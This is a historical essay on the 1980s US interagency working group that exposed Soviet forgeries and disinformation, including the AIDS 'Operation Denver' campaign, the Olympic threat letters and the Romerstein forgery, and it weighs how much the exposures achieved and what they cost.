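On 13 May 1981 a Turkish gunman, Mehmet Ali Ağca, shot and wounded Pope John Paul II. Western journalists later investigated a possible "Bulgarian connection", which also threw suspicion on Moscow. In July 1983, two forged telegrams appeared, supposedly from the American embassy in Rome. Schoen and Lamb write that the forgers wanted to blame the United States for the shooting. According to an American summary of Soviet operations held in the Reagan Library, the telegrams only presented the press coverage of the Bulgarian connection as a campaign that Washington had organised. The summary is probably more reliable because it dates from the period.

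The telegrams were excellent forgeries. *'Active Measures'*, an article from the time of Ağca's trial, notes that they contained some technical and format errors but read very much like authentic State Department cables. Kux recalled that it was quite difficult to identify them as Soviet. His group had to go through the text and point out the technical mistakes one by one. The embassy in Rome acted immediately to limit the damage, and the group exposed the telegrams in its September 1983 special report.

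According to Schoen and Lamb, one clue that the Rome telegrams were forged was the spelling "Brasilia", which suggested a translation from Russian, where Brazil is *Braziliya*. This detail is questionable because the State Department's study had already reported the spelling "Brazilia" in a different forgery, a fake Pentagon press release about the Falklands war that complained of "the stubborn policy of Argentina, Peru, Venezuela and Brazilia". The study came out in April 1983, three months before the telegrams surfaced.

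Soviet forgers may have made the same spelling mistake twice, but it seems likelier that Kux mixed up the two cases when he described them years later. There was an obvious reason to mention Brazil in a press release about a war in the South Atlantic, but not in a cable about the Pope's attacker, unless the cable listed the embassy in Brasilia among its recipients. Without the spelling, the known case against Moscow rests on technical errors, which show that the telegrams were fake, and a strong motive, which Bulgaria shared.

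### The Olympic letters

The forged Ku Klux Klan letters of July 1984 went to the Olympic committees of 20 African and Asian countries. They said the Los Angeles games were "for whites only" and threatened to lynch or shoot athletes who came. The Soviet Union was boycotting the games in revenge for the American boycott of the Moscow Olympics four years earlier.

Unusually, the letters in this case were attributed to the Klan rather than to an American official. The State Department could not vouch for the Klan, and a denial from the Klan itself would have reassured few people in Africa. Investigators therefore had to show that a real and violent organisation had not written the letters.

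*What's Old Is New Again* describes an assessment in which the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis gave senior officials its reasons for blaming Moscow, eleven days before the games began. The first reason was the language of the letters. They were postmarked within half an hour's drive of Washington, but their grammar suggested that the writers spoke a Slavic language. The writers also put a hyphen between "Ku" and "Klux", which the Klan did not do. The Soviet press left the hyphen out when it reported on the letters, perhaps because someone had noticed the mistake.

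The CIA also thought the Soviet media had picked up the story suspiciously fast, which fitted their habit of replaying planted stories. The CIA's third reason came from the FBI, which watched the Klan closely through informants and telephone taps. The bureau knew that the Klan had never targeted Asians or taken up the question of Third World countries at the Olympics.

Together these points made a good case, but the working group did not think it could say for certain that the letters were Soviet. The grammar suggested that the writer was a Slavic speaker but did not show whom that person worked for. The FBI's informant inside the KGB then confirmed that the letters were Soviet. The CIA's analysts may already have known about him when they wrote their assessment, so their confidence may have come partly from him as well as from the hyphens and postmarks.

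His identity remains uncertain. Schoen and Lamb, who interviewed group member James Milburn of the FBI, name Major Sergei Motorin. *What's Old Is New Again* considers Valery Martynov the most likely candidate but says no public document proves it. Martynov worked at the KGB's Washington residency and met his American handlers about twice a month. Motorin also worked at the Soviet embassy there, so their workplace doesn't show which man it was.

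Probably only a few KGB officers knew about the letters, so publishing details that only one of them could know would have helped the KGB identify the source. The group therefore reported the attribution as certain without revealing how it knew. In August 1984 the attorney general, William French Smith, publicly denounced the letters as Soviet disinformation.

This was an exception to Kux's preference for evidence that people could check for themselves, because they could see the hyphen but had to trust Washington about the rest. The precautions seem to have worked, since neither account connects the publicity with the informants' deaths. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer spying for Moscow, betrayed both Motorin and Martynov the following year, and the Soviet Union executed them.

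### The letter in Romerstein's name

In 1986 a forger used the name of Herbert Romerstein, who had been collecting Soviet forgeries for years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Forgeries from Moscow* describes the case without naming him. Romerstein had written an unclassified letter on USIA stationery to an American general, Robert Schweitzer. Vaclav Zluva, the press attaché at the Czechoslovak embassy in Washington, asked for a copy. Romerstein marked one in a special way before giving it to him.

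Later the *Washington Post* and *U.S. News & World Report* received anonymous copies of a letter supposedly from Romerstein to Senator David Durenberger, a former chairman of the Senate intelligence committee. The letter described a USIA campaign to exaggerate the number of deaths in the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Romerstein had not written it, and Durenberger had never received it. The forger had kept the letterhead and signature from the Schweitzer letter and replaced the text between them. Photocopying made this easy, but it also reproduced Romerstein's mark.

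The mark was better evidence than any spelling mistake because it connected the forgery to one sheet of paper and to the man who had asked for that sheet. When the Americans confronted Zluva, he denied any part in the forgery but admitted sending the copy to Prague. Either Czechoslovak or Soviet officers could have done the work. *The Christian Science Monitor* thought the copy had probably gone on to Moscow, but the mark could not show what happened after Prague. This hardly mattered for the group's purposes, since the two services worked closely together.

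The trick worked only because Romerstein was suspicious of an ordinary request and was lucky. It would have failed if the forger had used another sample of his signature, and the group could not mark every letter that American officials sent.

### The tape that was not Soviet

In July 1983 the group learned of a tape of a supposed conversation between Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher that made Thatcher look bad. Later that month it correctly told reporters that the tape was a fake, and it mentioned the tape again in a September report. Its members were about to tell Marvin Kalb of CBS that the tape was linked to Soviet disinformation, but they decided they were not sure enough.

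On 25 January 1984 the *Washington Post* reported that Crass, a British punk band, had confessed to making the tape in its recording studio. Schoen and Lamb write that the band meant to discredit the working group as well as Thatcher. That would be surprising, since few people outside Washington can have heard of the group. They also describe the hoaxers as Soviet sympathisers, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether the Soviets were involved.

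The group's success was partly luck, although Schoen and Lamb credit its caution. The members hesitated because the tape hurt Thatcher more than Reagan, and they expected a Soviet forger to aim at Reagan. But Soviet bloc services had often tried to divide the United States from Britain. The Hungarian defector Laszlo Szabo had been given that task in London, and the State Department thought the fake Falklands press release had the same aim. If the members had remembered those cases, they might have decided that the tape fitted the pattern perfectly. Their September report may also have misled readers. It was probably the special report *Soviet Active Measures*, and readers who found the tape mentioned under that title would naturally have blamed Moscow.

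### What each kind of evidence could prove

The evidence inside a document was the easiest to use in public, because a journalist in Nairobi or Rome could compare a forged cable with a genuine one and see the difference without trusting the American who pointed it out. This evidence worked well for showing that a document was forged, but it rarely identified the forger. Schoen and Lamb report that William Young, the group's executive secretary under Kux, learned with practice to recognise the work of individual KGB forgers. However, the group could not show an editor Young's sense of a forger's style as evidence.

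Secret sources could supply the missing attribution, as the FBI's informant did for the Olympic letters. But the group could use only part of what they said, and only when an agency agreed to release it, and the public could not check it. A mark planted in advance avoided both problems. Romerstein could explain it to anyone without endangering an informant, and it showed where the forger's raw material had come from. It was also the rarest of the three kinds of evidence, because someone had to prepare it before the forgery existed.

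In most cases the group had only the document and its own knowledge of Soviet habits. *What's Old Is New Again* cites Kathleen Bailey's recollection that members were often sure Moscow had invented a story but left it alone because they lacked proof.

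## Did exposing forgeries change anything?

Exposure probably helped persuade the Soviet government to drop one of its most damaging false stories, and it may have made some editors more careful. No good evidence shows that it changed what the public believed. Schoen and Lamb's boldest claim for the working group, that it helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union, has even less support.

Much of the case for the group's success comes from one episode. In the 1980s the KGB and its allies spread the story that American military scientists had created the AIDS virus. In October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev complained angrily to George Shultz about a State Department report that exposed the campaign, and within days the Soviet government promised to disavow the story.

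### How the AIDS story spread

On 17 July 1983 the *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in India, printed a front-page letter from an anonymous "well-known American scientist and anthropologist" under the headline "AIDS May Invade India: Mystery Disease Caused by U.S. Experiments". The writer claimed that the Pentagon had developed the germ at Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland, and was running similar experiments in neighbouring Pakistan. Doctors had first described AIDS only two years earlier, and nobody could yet say with confidence where it came from.

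The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, by the historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring, describes the next stage using files that Nehring found in the Bulgarian secret service archives. On 7 September 1985 the KGB sent its Bulgarian counterpart a telegram about a series of active measures to convince people abroad that AIDS came from secret American weapons experiments that had "spun out of control". As support, the KGB cited "facts" that had already appeared in the Indian press, which almost certainly meant the *Patriot* letter. This telegram is the earliest archival proof of the campaign. No known document shows who wrote the 1983 letter, but the *Patriot* often printed material from KGB agents, so the KGB is the obvious suspect.

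The official Soviet cultural weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* took up the story on 30 October 1985, about seven weeks after the telegram. Until then, according to Schoen and Lamb, the story had appeared only in minor publications, most of them controlled by the KGB or friendly to Moscow.

Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Germany, and his wife Lilli gave the campaign a scientific argument. They claimed that scientists at Fort Detrick had used genetic engineering to build HIV from two existing viruses, one of which infects sheep. In August and September 1986, a brochure containing their study circulated in Harare, Zimbabwe, at a summit of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members belonged to neither superpower's bloc. The brochure was titled "AIDS: USA home-made evil, NOT out of AFRICA".

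The title shows why the theory appealed to African readers. Many Western scientists thought, correctly, that HIV had passed to humans from other primates in Africa. In *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, an MIT Press Reader interview with the historian Mark Kramer, Selvage explains that many Africans took this as an attempt to blame them for the disease. The evidence was still thin, and the Segals offered an alternative that blamed someone else.

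On 10 October 1986, officers from the American embassy in East Germany met Lilli Segal, who had co-written the study, and pointed out its mistakes, but she repeated her claims. TASS ran the story again the same day, and a few days later a weekly in Kampala ran the headline "USA Warmongers Manufactured AIDS". According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the campaign's breakthrough came when the *Sunday Express* in London picked up the story. In 1987 Dan Rather reported the Soviet accusation on the *CBS Evening News* without asking the American government for a response.

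Schoen and Lamb report that in 1987 alone the story appeared more than 40 times in the Soviet-controlled press, and that media in over 80 countries repeated it in 30 languages. These figures measure how widely the story circulated, not how many people believed it.

The American response also grew. On 27 August 1987 the State Department sent *AIDS Disinformation* (1987), an unclassified telegram about recent Soviet coverage, to every American embassy and consulate, with a copy to the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta. Charles Wick, the head of USIA, walked out of a meeting with Valentin Falin, the head of the Soviet press agency Novosti, when Falin insisted that the AIDS story was true. The working group's second report to Congress, *Soviet Influence Activities*, then examined the campaign in detail. The State Department put a *Pravda* cartoon from October 1986 about the Pentagon's "AIDS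 specialists" on the cover, so readers could see that the accusation had appeared in the Soviet Communist Party's own newspaper.

### Gorbachev's complaint

By Schoen and Lamb's account, Gorbachev held up a copy of the report with passages marked and underlined. He said it contained "shocking revelations" and amounted to "nourishing hatred" of the Soviet Union. He also thought it contradicted the spirit of *glasnost*, his policy of greater openness. Shultz, who had not read the report, refused to apologise. He listed examples of hostile Soviet behaviour and called the AIDS accusations "bum dope", slang for bad information.

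Accounts of the meeting give different dates. Schoen and Lamb put it three days before the Soviet promise of 30 October 1987, which would make it 27 October. Ward, Pierson and Beyer (2019), in *Formative Battles*, put the confrontation in 1986, before the report existed.

The best evidence comes from Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, who was present. The Reagan Library's *The President* (2025), a folder of his papers, includes the account he cabled to Reagan from his aircraft. He dated the conversation 23 October 1987, and the cable's transmission time is late that night. *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Politico-Military Affairs (Holmes)* records that Shultz was back in Washington on 28 October, telling former officials about his recent meetings with Gorbachev. The Soviet promise therefore came a week after the complaint.

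The report's date causes similar confusion. Schoen and Lamb write that it had been out for three months and was about to be forgotten when Gorbachev made it famous. It is dated August 1987, but the State Department released it in October, so the public had had it for at most about three weeks when Gorbachev drew attention to it. Congress may have received it earlier. The short interval makes Shultz's ignorance of the report less surprising and suggests somebody in Moscow was reading the group's work closely.

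Carlucci's cable also shows that the complaint was a small part of the meeting. The conversation lasted four and a half hours, and nearly all of his 34 numbered points concern missiles, space weapons and a possible summit in Washington. He mentioned the complaint only in a note at the end, where he called it a "diatribe" of about half an hour on a State Department publication that neither he nor Shultz had seen. He didn't give its title or mention AIDS. Still, Gorbachev spent about half an hour on the report when he had nuclear weapons to discuss, so he clearly cared about it or wanted the Americans to think he did.

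### Why Moscow backed down

Schoen and Lamb write that the exchange with Shultz triggered the change in Soviet policy. They also credit the group with later concessions, including face-to-face talks about disinformation and a fax line on which either government could complain immediately about a false story. The timing is consistent with their explanation, but also with others.

The most important alternative explanation is arms control. On 23 October Gorbachev wanted to finish a nearly complete treaty removing intermediate-range nuclear missiles and to make progress on larger cuts in long-range weapons. He said he wanted to visit the United States but the visit had to produce results. The two sides could not agree on Reagan's plans for missile defence in space, so the meeting ended without a date for a summit. Gorbachev then gave way, and on 30 October Reagan announced a summit in Washington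 in December. On the same day the Soviet government promised to disavow the AIDS story. The treaty would need the votes of American senators, so Gorbachev had good reason to stop Soviet newspapers from accusing the Pentagon of starting the epidemic.

AIDS itself may have been another reason. American officials refused to cooperate with the Soviet Union on AIDS research while the campaign continued, and this would have mattered more as the disease spread in the Soviet Union. History News Network links the end of the campaign to the Soviet epidemic. But a slowly growing epidemic can't explain why the change came in the last week of October.

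Scientists, including some in the Soviet Union, also objected to the theory. Their objections made the story harder to defend and may have given the government a respectable way to abandon it. However, Soviet media had kept repeating the story despite such objections, so the objections probably weren't decisive on their own.

Exposure and Gorbachev's interest in arms control probably both influenced the Soviet decision. The Americans had protested about the AIDS story for years, but Soviet officials had insisted that their reporting was accurate. By October 1987 Gorbachev wanted a summit with Washington, which the story could endanger. Otherwise he could have ignored the group's report, as Soviet leaders had ignored earlier ones. The report also mattered because it had turned a scattered rumour into a documented charge against his government. Without it, the campaign might have remained a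 minor irritation that neither side raised at that level. Soviet records of the decision might settle the matter, but researchers have never had access to the KGB's foreign intelligence archive.

Selvage is more cautious than Schoen and Lamb. He says continued exposure caused an international backlash and put effective pressure on Moscow "to curtail or at least to limit" its activities. "Limit" is easier to support, because Moscow's allies did not all stop. In 1989 West German public television showed a documentary in which the Segals explained their theory, and Britain's Channel Four broadcast an English version the next year. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police and intelligence service, claimed to have secretly paid part of the cost. It also encouraged the Bulgarians and apparently the Czechoslovaks to help sell the film abroad. The two film-makers strenuously deny any Stasi involvement.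 Whoever is right about the money, Stasi officers were still promoting the AIDS story two years after the Soviet promise. Russia's intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's role only in 1992.

### Who ran the campaign, and how well it worked

Historians accept that the KGB was behind the international campaign, but they disagree about the Stasi's contribution. Selvage gives the Stasi a central role alongside the KGB. In September 1986 its active measures division drafted a plan promising the Bulgarians a "scientific study" proving that AIDS came from American weapons research. Later talks between the two services showed that this meant the Segals' work. The division's deputy director, Wolfgang Mutz, hinted that his service had helped to photocopy and distribute the Harare brochure, and claimed that it had first drawn Jakob Segal to the subject.

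Sceptics reply that such accounts repeat the Stasi's boasts as fact, because later writers assumed the service was extraordinarily competent and so believed officers who exaggerated or invented their achievements.

The sceptics have a good point about Mutz, who was describing his division's work to an allied service and had every reason to make it sound impressive. Segal always said publicly that he began his research on his own initiative in the summer of 1985. The surviving files show that the Stasi registered one or both of the Segals as "contact persons", a category that didn't require them to know whom they were dealing with. They also show that the Stasi gave Segal at least one piece of advice about the study, but not whether he took it. About 90 per cent of the files of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch disappeared in 1989 and 1990, including the dossier on this operation, so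 the extent of the Stasi's influence on the Segals may never be known.

Journalists usually call the AIDS disinformation operation "Infektion", but the Stasi registered it in July 1986 as "Denver". The name "Infektion" comes from Günter Bohnsack, a former officer of the Stasi's active measures division whose office was not directly involved. Selvage and Nehring did not find the word in any Bulgarian or East German file about AIDS. A popular documentary that set out to debunk Soviet and Russian disinformation even used the wrong name as its title.

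The KGB thought the campaign had succeeded. In a 1987 telegram, it told the Bulgarians that the joint effort had spread the story widely and that Segal's publications had "gained considerable resonance in African countries". The KGB was assessing its own work, and it was judging how widely the story had circulated. Selvage still concludes that the campaign worked better than the KGB and the Stasi had expected. *What's Old Is New Again* argues that Soviet disinformation had a limited effect because it only magnified existing divisions in American society.

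These views can be reconciled, since the story could spread far in Africa and India while adding little to suspicions Americans already had. By 1983 some gay Americans were accusing their government of creating the virus to kill them. Some African Americans came to believe similar theories. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed black men with syphilis for forty years without giving them effective treatment, made these theories seem plausible. The KGB quoted American conspiracy theorists, who in turn began to quote texts linked to the KGB.

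The KGB's main addition seems to have been the location, Fort Detrick. Selvage and Nehring suggest using the name as a tracer, because a theory that mentions it probably draws, at least indirectly, on Soviet disinformation. The tracer can show where part of a rumour came from, but not whether that part persuaded anyone. Even Lyndon LaRouche, a right-wing American who repeatedly ran for president, claimed that Soviet infiltrators had made the virus at Fort Detrick. Moscow attacked him for it, but his organisation and the KGB apparently borrowed from each other.

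### Soviet output and spending

If exposure discouraged forgers, the number of forgeries should eventually have fallen. Instead, the number that American officials detected rose between 1980 and 1983. The KGB may have been forging more, but the Americans had also begun looking much harder in 1981, so they could have found more even if the KGB's output hadn't changed.

A fall in the count would have been just as hard to interpret. The KGB could have responded to exposure by showing more of its forgeries to ministers in private, where American officials were less likely to hear of them. Without Soviet production figures, we can't tell from the count whether the group deterred anyone.

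Schoen and Lamb go much further, writing that the group drove up the cost of Soviet disinformation and "helped bankrupt the country". The American estimate of $3 billion can't support this claim, because it is a single year's figure from 1980, before the group existed, and can't show that the cost rose, or why.

The staff numbers don't support the claim either. Service A's headquarters gained only about 30 officers in the decade to 1985, and the group first met more than halfway through that decade. The extra salaries were trivial compared with the cost of the Soviet armed forces or the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Schoen and Lamb's other argument, that the group helped to convince Gorbachev that disinformation against the United States was counterproductive. The KGB could have spent more at first and cut back later, but that would need evidence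 too.

Their claim that the group was efficient is stronger, since even modest results could have justified the small cost of a part-time committee.

### Editors and Olympic committees

The evidence is better for intermediaries, the people who decide whether to pass a story on, because some of their decisions are visible. An Austrian publication that received a suspicious document checked it with the American embassy before printing it, which was the habit the group's briefing tours were meant to teach. But this is only one case, and a careful editor might have checked anyway. In January 1982, more than a year before the first tour, editors in Athens had refused to print a forged letter.

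Admirers of the group also cite the letters that threatened African and Asian athletes before the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics, since no African team withdrew because of them. The reason is hard to establish. The attorney general did not denounce the letters until August, after the games had opened on 28 July, so his speech can't have persuaded anybody to come. Earlier reassurances from American officials may have helped, or the teams, after years of training, may have ignored anonymous threats anyway.

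Schoen and Lamb add that influential foreign media came to accept the American accusation that the Soviets were running an organised campaign. They also find that the group changed minds in Washington, where most national security officials had once thought Soviet disinformation too unimportant to answer. The group could have done very little abroad if its own government had kept dismissing the subject.

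The AIDS campaign is the main evidence against a general improvement among journalists. The *Sunday Express* and CBS ran the story in 1986 and 1987, when the group had been publishing for at least five years. This may be partly because the group had taught editors to recognise forged documents, and this story didn't depend on one. An editor could check a suspicious cable for a wrong postcode or ask its supposed author about it. The Segals were real scientists who had signed their own study, and checking it required a virologist. The embassy could only deny the charge, which was weak evidence because it would have denied a true charge too.

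### What the public believed

Nobody surveyed public opinion in the affected countries before and after the group exposed a forgery, so there is no direct way to measure whether exposure changed people's minds. Later surveys in the United States found that some people believed HIV was man-made, but they can't show where the belief came from. Respondents could have heard it from a Soviet source, an American activist or a neighbour, or come to believe it because of what they knew about Tuskegee.

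The belief matters because it is associated with dangerous behaviour. Selvage and Nehring's Wilson Center article cites Nicoli Nattrass, a South African researcher, on studies from the United States and South Africa. People who held conspiracy beliefs about AIDS were more likely to have risky sex and less likely to take an HIV test or keep to their treatment. Distrust of doctors and governments could cause both the belief and the behaviour, so these studies don't prove that the story caused infections.

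Some writers hold the KGB partly responsible for deaths in South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki's government delayed treatment with effective AIDS drugs in the early 2000s. In the interview with Kramer, Selvage cites an estimate that the delay contributed to as many as 300,000 additional deaths. He says that Mbeki and his health minister believed conspiracy theories from the internet, including the one about Fort Detrick. History News Network links Mbeki to Soviet disinformation more directly, writing that he cited Soviet sources when he rejected the scientific consensus that HIV causes AIDS.

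The direct connection is doubtful because the two ideas conflict. The Segals' theory was that Americans had built HIV and that HIV caused AIDS. Somebody who fully believed it would have had good reason to want drugs that attacked the virus. Soviet disinformation may have added to a general distrust of Western medicine, which made other false theories easier to accept, but nobody can say how many of the deaths would have happened without it.

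The story also continued to circulate after the fall of the Soviet government, which had promised to disavow it. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, Russian state media promoted a version in which Western governments had engineered the virus to kill black Africans. In February 2018 the French edition of Sputnik, a Russian state news service, cited Jakob Segal's theory about Fort Detrick in an article on the dangers of American military bases.

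## What did the work cost, and where did it stop?

The working group cost very little to run. In 1987 Lee Hamilton, who chaired a House subcommittee on Europe and the Middle East, asked the State Department what the group's public report had cost. The department replied that it had spent $12,000 on printing and mailing 5,000 copies. Kathleen Bailey, the main editor, had put in about 200 hours, worth $4,848. Together these came to almost $17,000, or about $3.40 a copy. Schoen and Lamb's estimate of "a few thousand dollars" for producing the public reports covers Bailey's time but not the printing.

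Even this larger figure covers only one person's work. Fewer than 20 officials worked part-time in the group, and they spent almost a year on the 1987 report while their own agencies paid their salaries.

### Costs that other agencies paid

The group also got its information free. The CIA paid for the forgery database and the specialists who used it, the FBI ran the informants, and diplomats collected the newspaper cuttings. The State Department told Hamilton that one aim had been to avoid "placing additional information-collection requirements on any agency". But the group had instructed USIA's offices abroad to report every forgery and false story they came across, so the work took up people's time even though it never appeared in a budget.

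Engelsberg Ideas puts the average annual budget of America's Cold War information services at $480 million. Nearly all of that must have paid for other things, so the figure doesn't show what the group cost. But the group could not have worked as it did without people already stationed abroad who read the local press and knew the editors.

The work also required someone to follow Soviet broadcasts. David Hertzberg, who wrote most of the group's papers, learned much about Soviet methods from translations by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, an American government monitoring service. Its British equivalent, BBC Monitoring, gives an idea of the labour involved. *Soviet Subversion, Disinformation and Propaganda* (Cull, Gatov and colleagues, 2017) reports that 60 to 70 people there followed Soviet radio, television and news agency reports every day.

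Defectors needed money and practical help to resettle. The CIA gave Stanislav Levchenko, the KGB officer from Tokyo, a cover identity and financial support under a law that let it bring in up to 100 people a year, with their families, outside the normal immigration rules. Many defectors found life in the West difficult, and Cull and colleagues note that some went back to the Soviet Union, which discouraged others from coming. The Jamestown Foundation, set up to support defectors, helped them with housing, jobs, language lessons and driving permits.

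The risk to informants can't be measured. Some CIA officials feared that regular publication would reveal how the agency collected its information, or provoke Moscow into retaliating against its agents. There is no known case of either happening. The FBI's source for the Olympic letters died because Aldrich Ames betrayed him, not because the group had published anything. But the group protected its informants by leaving out much of its best evidence.

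### A forgery from a friend

The transcript that reached Ed Koch, the mayor of New York, in 1983 showed that the group could not treat all forgers alike. It recorded promises that Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had supposedly made to the Saudi government about selling it M-1 tanks. Koch, a prominent supporter of Israel, wrote to Weinberger demanding an explanation. The Pentagon did not know how to answer and asked the working group for help.

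Kux traced the transcript to the Israeli consul general by telephoning one of Koch's aides. Then the FBI's New York office, acting on its own, sent agents to question the mayor. Koch, furious, complained to the bureau's director that Weinberger was trying to deny him his constitutional right to comment on national policy, and in December the *New York Times* reported the quarrel on its front page. When the group drafted a statement for the State Department's spokesman, Kux recalled, it was told to "go away and shut up".

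Most of this account depends on Kux's memory. His telephone call established who had given Koch the transcript, but not who had forged it, and the consul general might have believed it was genuine. The group required evidence strong enough for a grand jury, and the case against Israel may not have met that standard. But Kux doesn't suggest that anyone stopped the case for that reason. He thought the group should expose every forgery aimed at the United States, but his superiors didn't want a public row with an ally.

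A Pentagon official told Schoen and Lamb that other allies had also forged documents affecting American interests and that nobody had challenged them. Friendly governments also received milder protection, as when Bailey's first report to Congress left out some details because the State Department's regional offices objected to them. Readers who relied on the group's publications would have learned a lot about Soviet forgery but almost nothing about forgery by anyone else.

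### The nuclear freeze movement

In the summer of 1982 a demonstration against the nuclear arms race drew almost a million people to Central Park in New York. A resolution calling for an immediate freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons came within two votes of passing the House of Representatives that August. President Reagan opposed the freeze and told veterans' groups that its campaigners were "honest and sincere people" whom others were manipulating to weaken America.

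The movement's leaders called the accusation a red herring, and reporters asked the White House for evidence. The White House pointed them to two of the working group's publications: a special report on active measures and a paper on the World Peace Council, a Soviet front organisation. The House Intelligence Committee then released an unclassified version of its July report on Soviet active measures. The committee's chairman, the Democrat Edward Boland, said the report confirmed that Moscow spent heavily on influencing people and events abroad. He added that Soviet agents had had "no significant influence" on the freeze movement. Bill Young, a Republican on the committee, replied that the report had drawn no conclusions about the movement because the movement had not been its focus.

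Schoen and Lamb write that the World Peace Council, the American Communist Party and other Soviet fronts had a role in the freeze movement's leadership and planning, but they don't say how large it was. This is compatible with Boland's statement, because communists could sit on a planning committee without changing what a million people thought about nuclear weapons, and many of those people had obvious reasons of their own for wanting fewer. Evidence that Moscow controlled the World Peace Council could not prove that the council controlled the movement.

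The White House had therefore used the group's work to support a claim that the work could not prove. It had also used material about a foreign government against American citizens in a close political fight. Schoen and Lamb think the group cared mainly that active measures had become a subject of national debate. But the group depended on people believing that it dealt in facts, and the publicity gave half the country a reason to see it as the president's ally. Later disputes over government units and censorship have involved a similar suspicion.

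Robert Baraz, who ran the State Department office where Hertzberg worked, still had the episode in mind in 1985. When he passed on German praise for one of Hertzberg's papers, he said that if such work "is done right" nobody asks why the department is chasing red herrings.

### When Shultz had had enough

Diplomats had worried about the timing of exposures from the beginning. In October 1986 some State Department officials objected to releasing the first report to Congress just before Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, but they were overruled. A year later the second report angered Gorbachev, who complained about it to Secretary of State George Shultz. This time the group seems to have lost the department's support because of its success.

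Schoen and Lamb state in their summary that Shultz moved on his own to stop the group's output and that Congress had to step in. Their evidence is thinner than this suggests, because it comes from one career intelligence officer at the State Department, who asked them not to name him. He said that Shultz came back from Moscow irritated and made it clear that he wanted no more trouble of this kind, which the staff took to mean no more reports. In his memoirs, Shultz dismissed the report as something Congress had required and the intelligence agencies had largely written. This fits the officer's story but doesn't confirm it.

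The publication dates are also consistent with an order from above. The department issued reports in 1986 and 1987, none in 1988, and another in September 1989, after Shultz had left office. But its new disinformation office was losing staff and had internal quarrels, so it might have missed a year without such an order. Shultz had sounded firm in public, saying on television on 26 October 1987 that he had answered Gorbachev bluntly to show that the United States would stand up for its interests.

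Some of the group's members felt they had to lobby Congress to move the work elsewhere. In the spring of 1988 the House Appropriations Committee told USIA to write the next report, which it delivered in June. USIA's director, Charles Wick, had long wanted to lead the effort. The move kept the reports going but weakened cooperation between agencies. Todd Leventhal of USIA did most of the work on the new report. Schoen and Lamb suggest that other agencies may not have trusted USIA to lead.

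Later that year, the two governments agreed on regular talks and a fax line, which suited Soviet leaders because they kept the arguments out of the newspapers. After a private complaint, an official could correct a story without public humiliation. But readers who had already seen the story might never hear that anyone had complained.

### A few experts and one spy

The group had few replacements for its most knowledgeable members. Andrew Sheren, a CIA officer and the group's executive secretary, doubted that it could have been effective without Herbert Romerstein. But Romerstein did not usually write the group's papers, so it also depended on Hertzberg, and later Bailey, to get them finished.

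Little of this knowledge passed automatically from one leader to the next. Bailey's executive secretary remembered showing Bailey old minutes and papers when she arrived, but Bailey did not know the terms "Report-Analyze-Publicize" or "grand jury standard". By the early 1990s, most of the experienced members had left and USIA was moving the money for its two disinformation posts to other purposes, though the saving was trivial. Leventhal carried on alone until he left the government in 1996.

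Some former members later wondered whether a unit like theirs could have spared President George W. Bush an embarrassment before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when he treated a story based on forged documents about uranium from Niger as credible. They may be right, but the idea is convenient for people who regretted the group's end. Even if such a unit had existed, officials might not have consulted it.

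Robert Hanssen, the Soviet spy who joined the meetings during the group's decline, was the FBI's liaison with the State Department's intelligence bureau. David Major, the superior who had sent him, remembered that he showed great interest in active measures. Major withdrew him in April 1990.

Nobody has shown what Hanssen told the Soviets about the group, if anything. He could have reported which fakes the Americans suspected but could not prove, which would have helped the forgers more than the published papers did. The damage was probably limited, because the important cases were over and Hanssen had access to more valuable secrets at the FBI. The agencies' habit of clearing information before their representatives could share it had frustrated the group for years, but it may also have helped by restricting what a spy at its meetings could learn.

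### Deceiving Gaddafi

The group's first report to Congress became public in early October 1986, when newspapers were reporting that the Reagan administration had misused the press to deceive Muammar Gaddafi, the Libyan leader. On 8 October the *Washington Post* mentioned these reports in the first sentence of an article about the working group. Schoen and Lamb interpret this as the newspaper's hint that "everyone does it".

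The hint did not make the group's findings any less accurate, but readers could fairly ask why they should believe one part of the administration about Soviet lies when another part stood accused of deceiving the press. The report attracted hundreds of requests for copies despite the Libya affair. The *Post* later treated the forged letter in Romerstein's name as a serious story about Soviet methods, which Schoen and Lamb present as a sign that journalists were learning. But both events happened in 1986, which left the newspaper little time to change its mind. Its journalists may just have thought that both governments were capable of deceiving them.

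Romerstein answered this kind of suspicion by saying that the United States did not use "political propaganda forgeries" against the Soviet Union, and that he had seen no evidence of any in his years overseeing the CIA for Congress. His carefully limited denial did not cover the documents that the CIA had forged against Italian socialists in 1948, or false stories that involved no forged document. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, for example, the CIA planted reports in Muslim countries about "Invasion Day celebrations" at Soviet embassies, according to Engelsberg Ideas. The Iran-Contra investigation also found that another Reagan-era group, similar to Kux's, had produced forgeries and tried to influence American opinion.

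Some American diplomats had foreseen this problem. They knew their own government ran secret political operations, and they feared that accusing Moscow would lead each side to expose the other.

### Britain's forgers

The British government created the Information Research Department, a secretive part of the Foreign Office, in 1948 to counter Soviet propaganda. It operated until 1977 and had a staff of 300 at its peak. Parliament funded it through the "Secret Vote", a budget whose details were not public. The department studied Soviet methods and quietly passed material to embassies, politicians, journalists and the BBC. It also subsidised books and paid for translations of George Orwell's *Animal Farm*. In 2017, Cull and colleagues described its output in the 1950s and 1960s as a steady stream of facts about Soviet life.

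Using files that the British government released in 2019 and 2020, the historian Rory Cormac traced around 350 operations in which the department forged documents or invented organisations. The programme ran from 1951 to 1975 and peaked in 1966, according to his *UK “Black” Productions*. It mainly targeted Soviet activity in Africa and Asia, where Britain wanted to keep its influence as its empire ended. Ministers from both main parties approved it.

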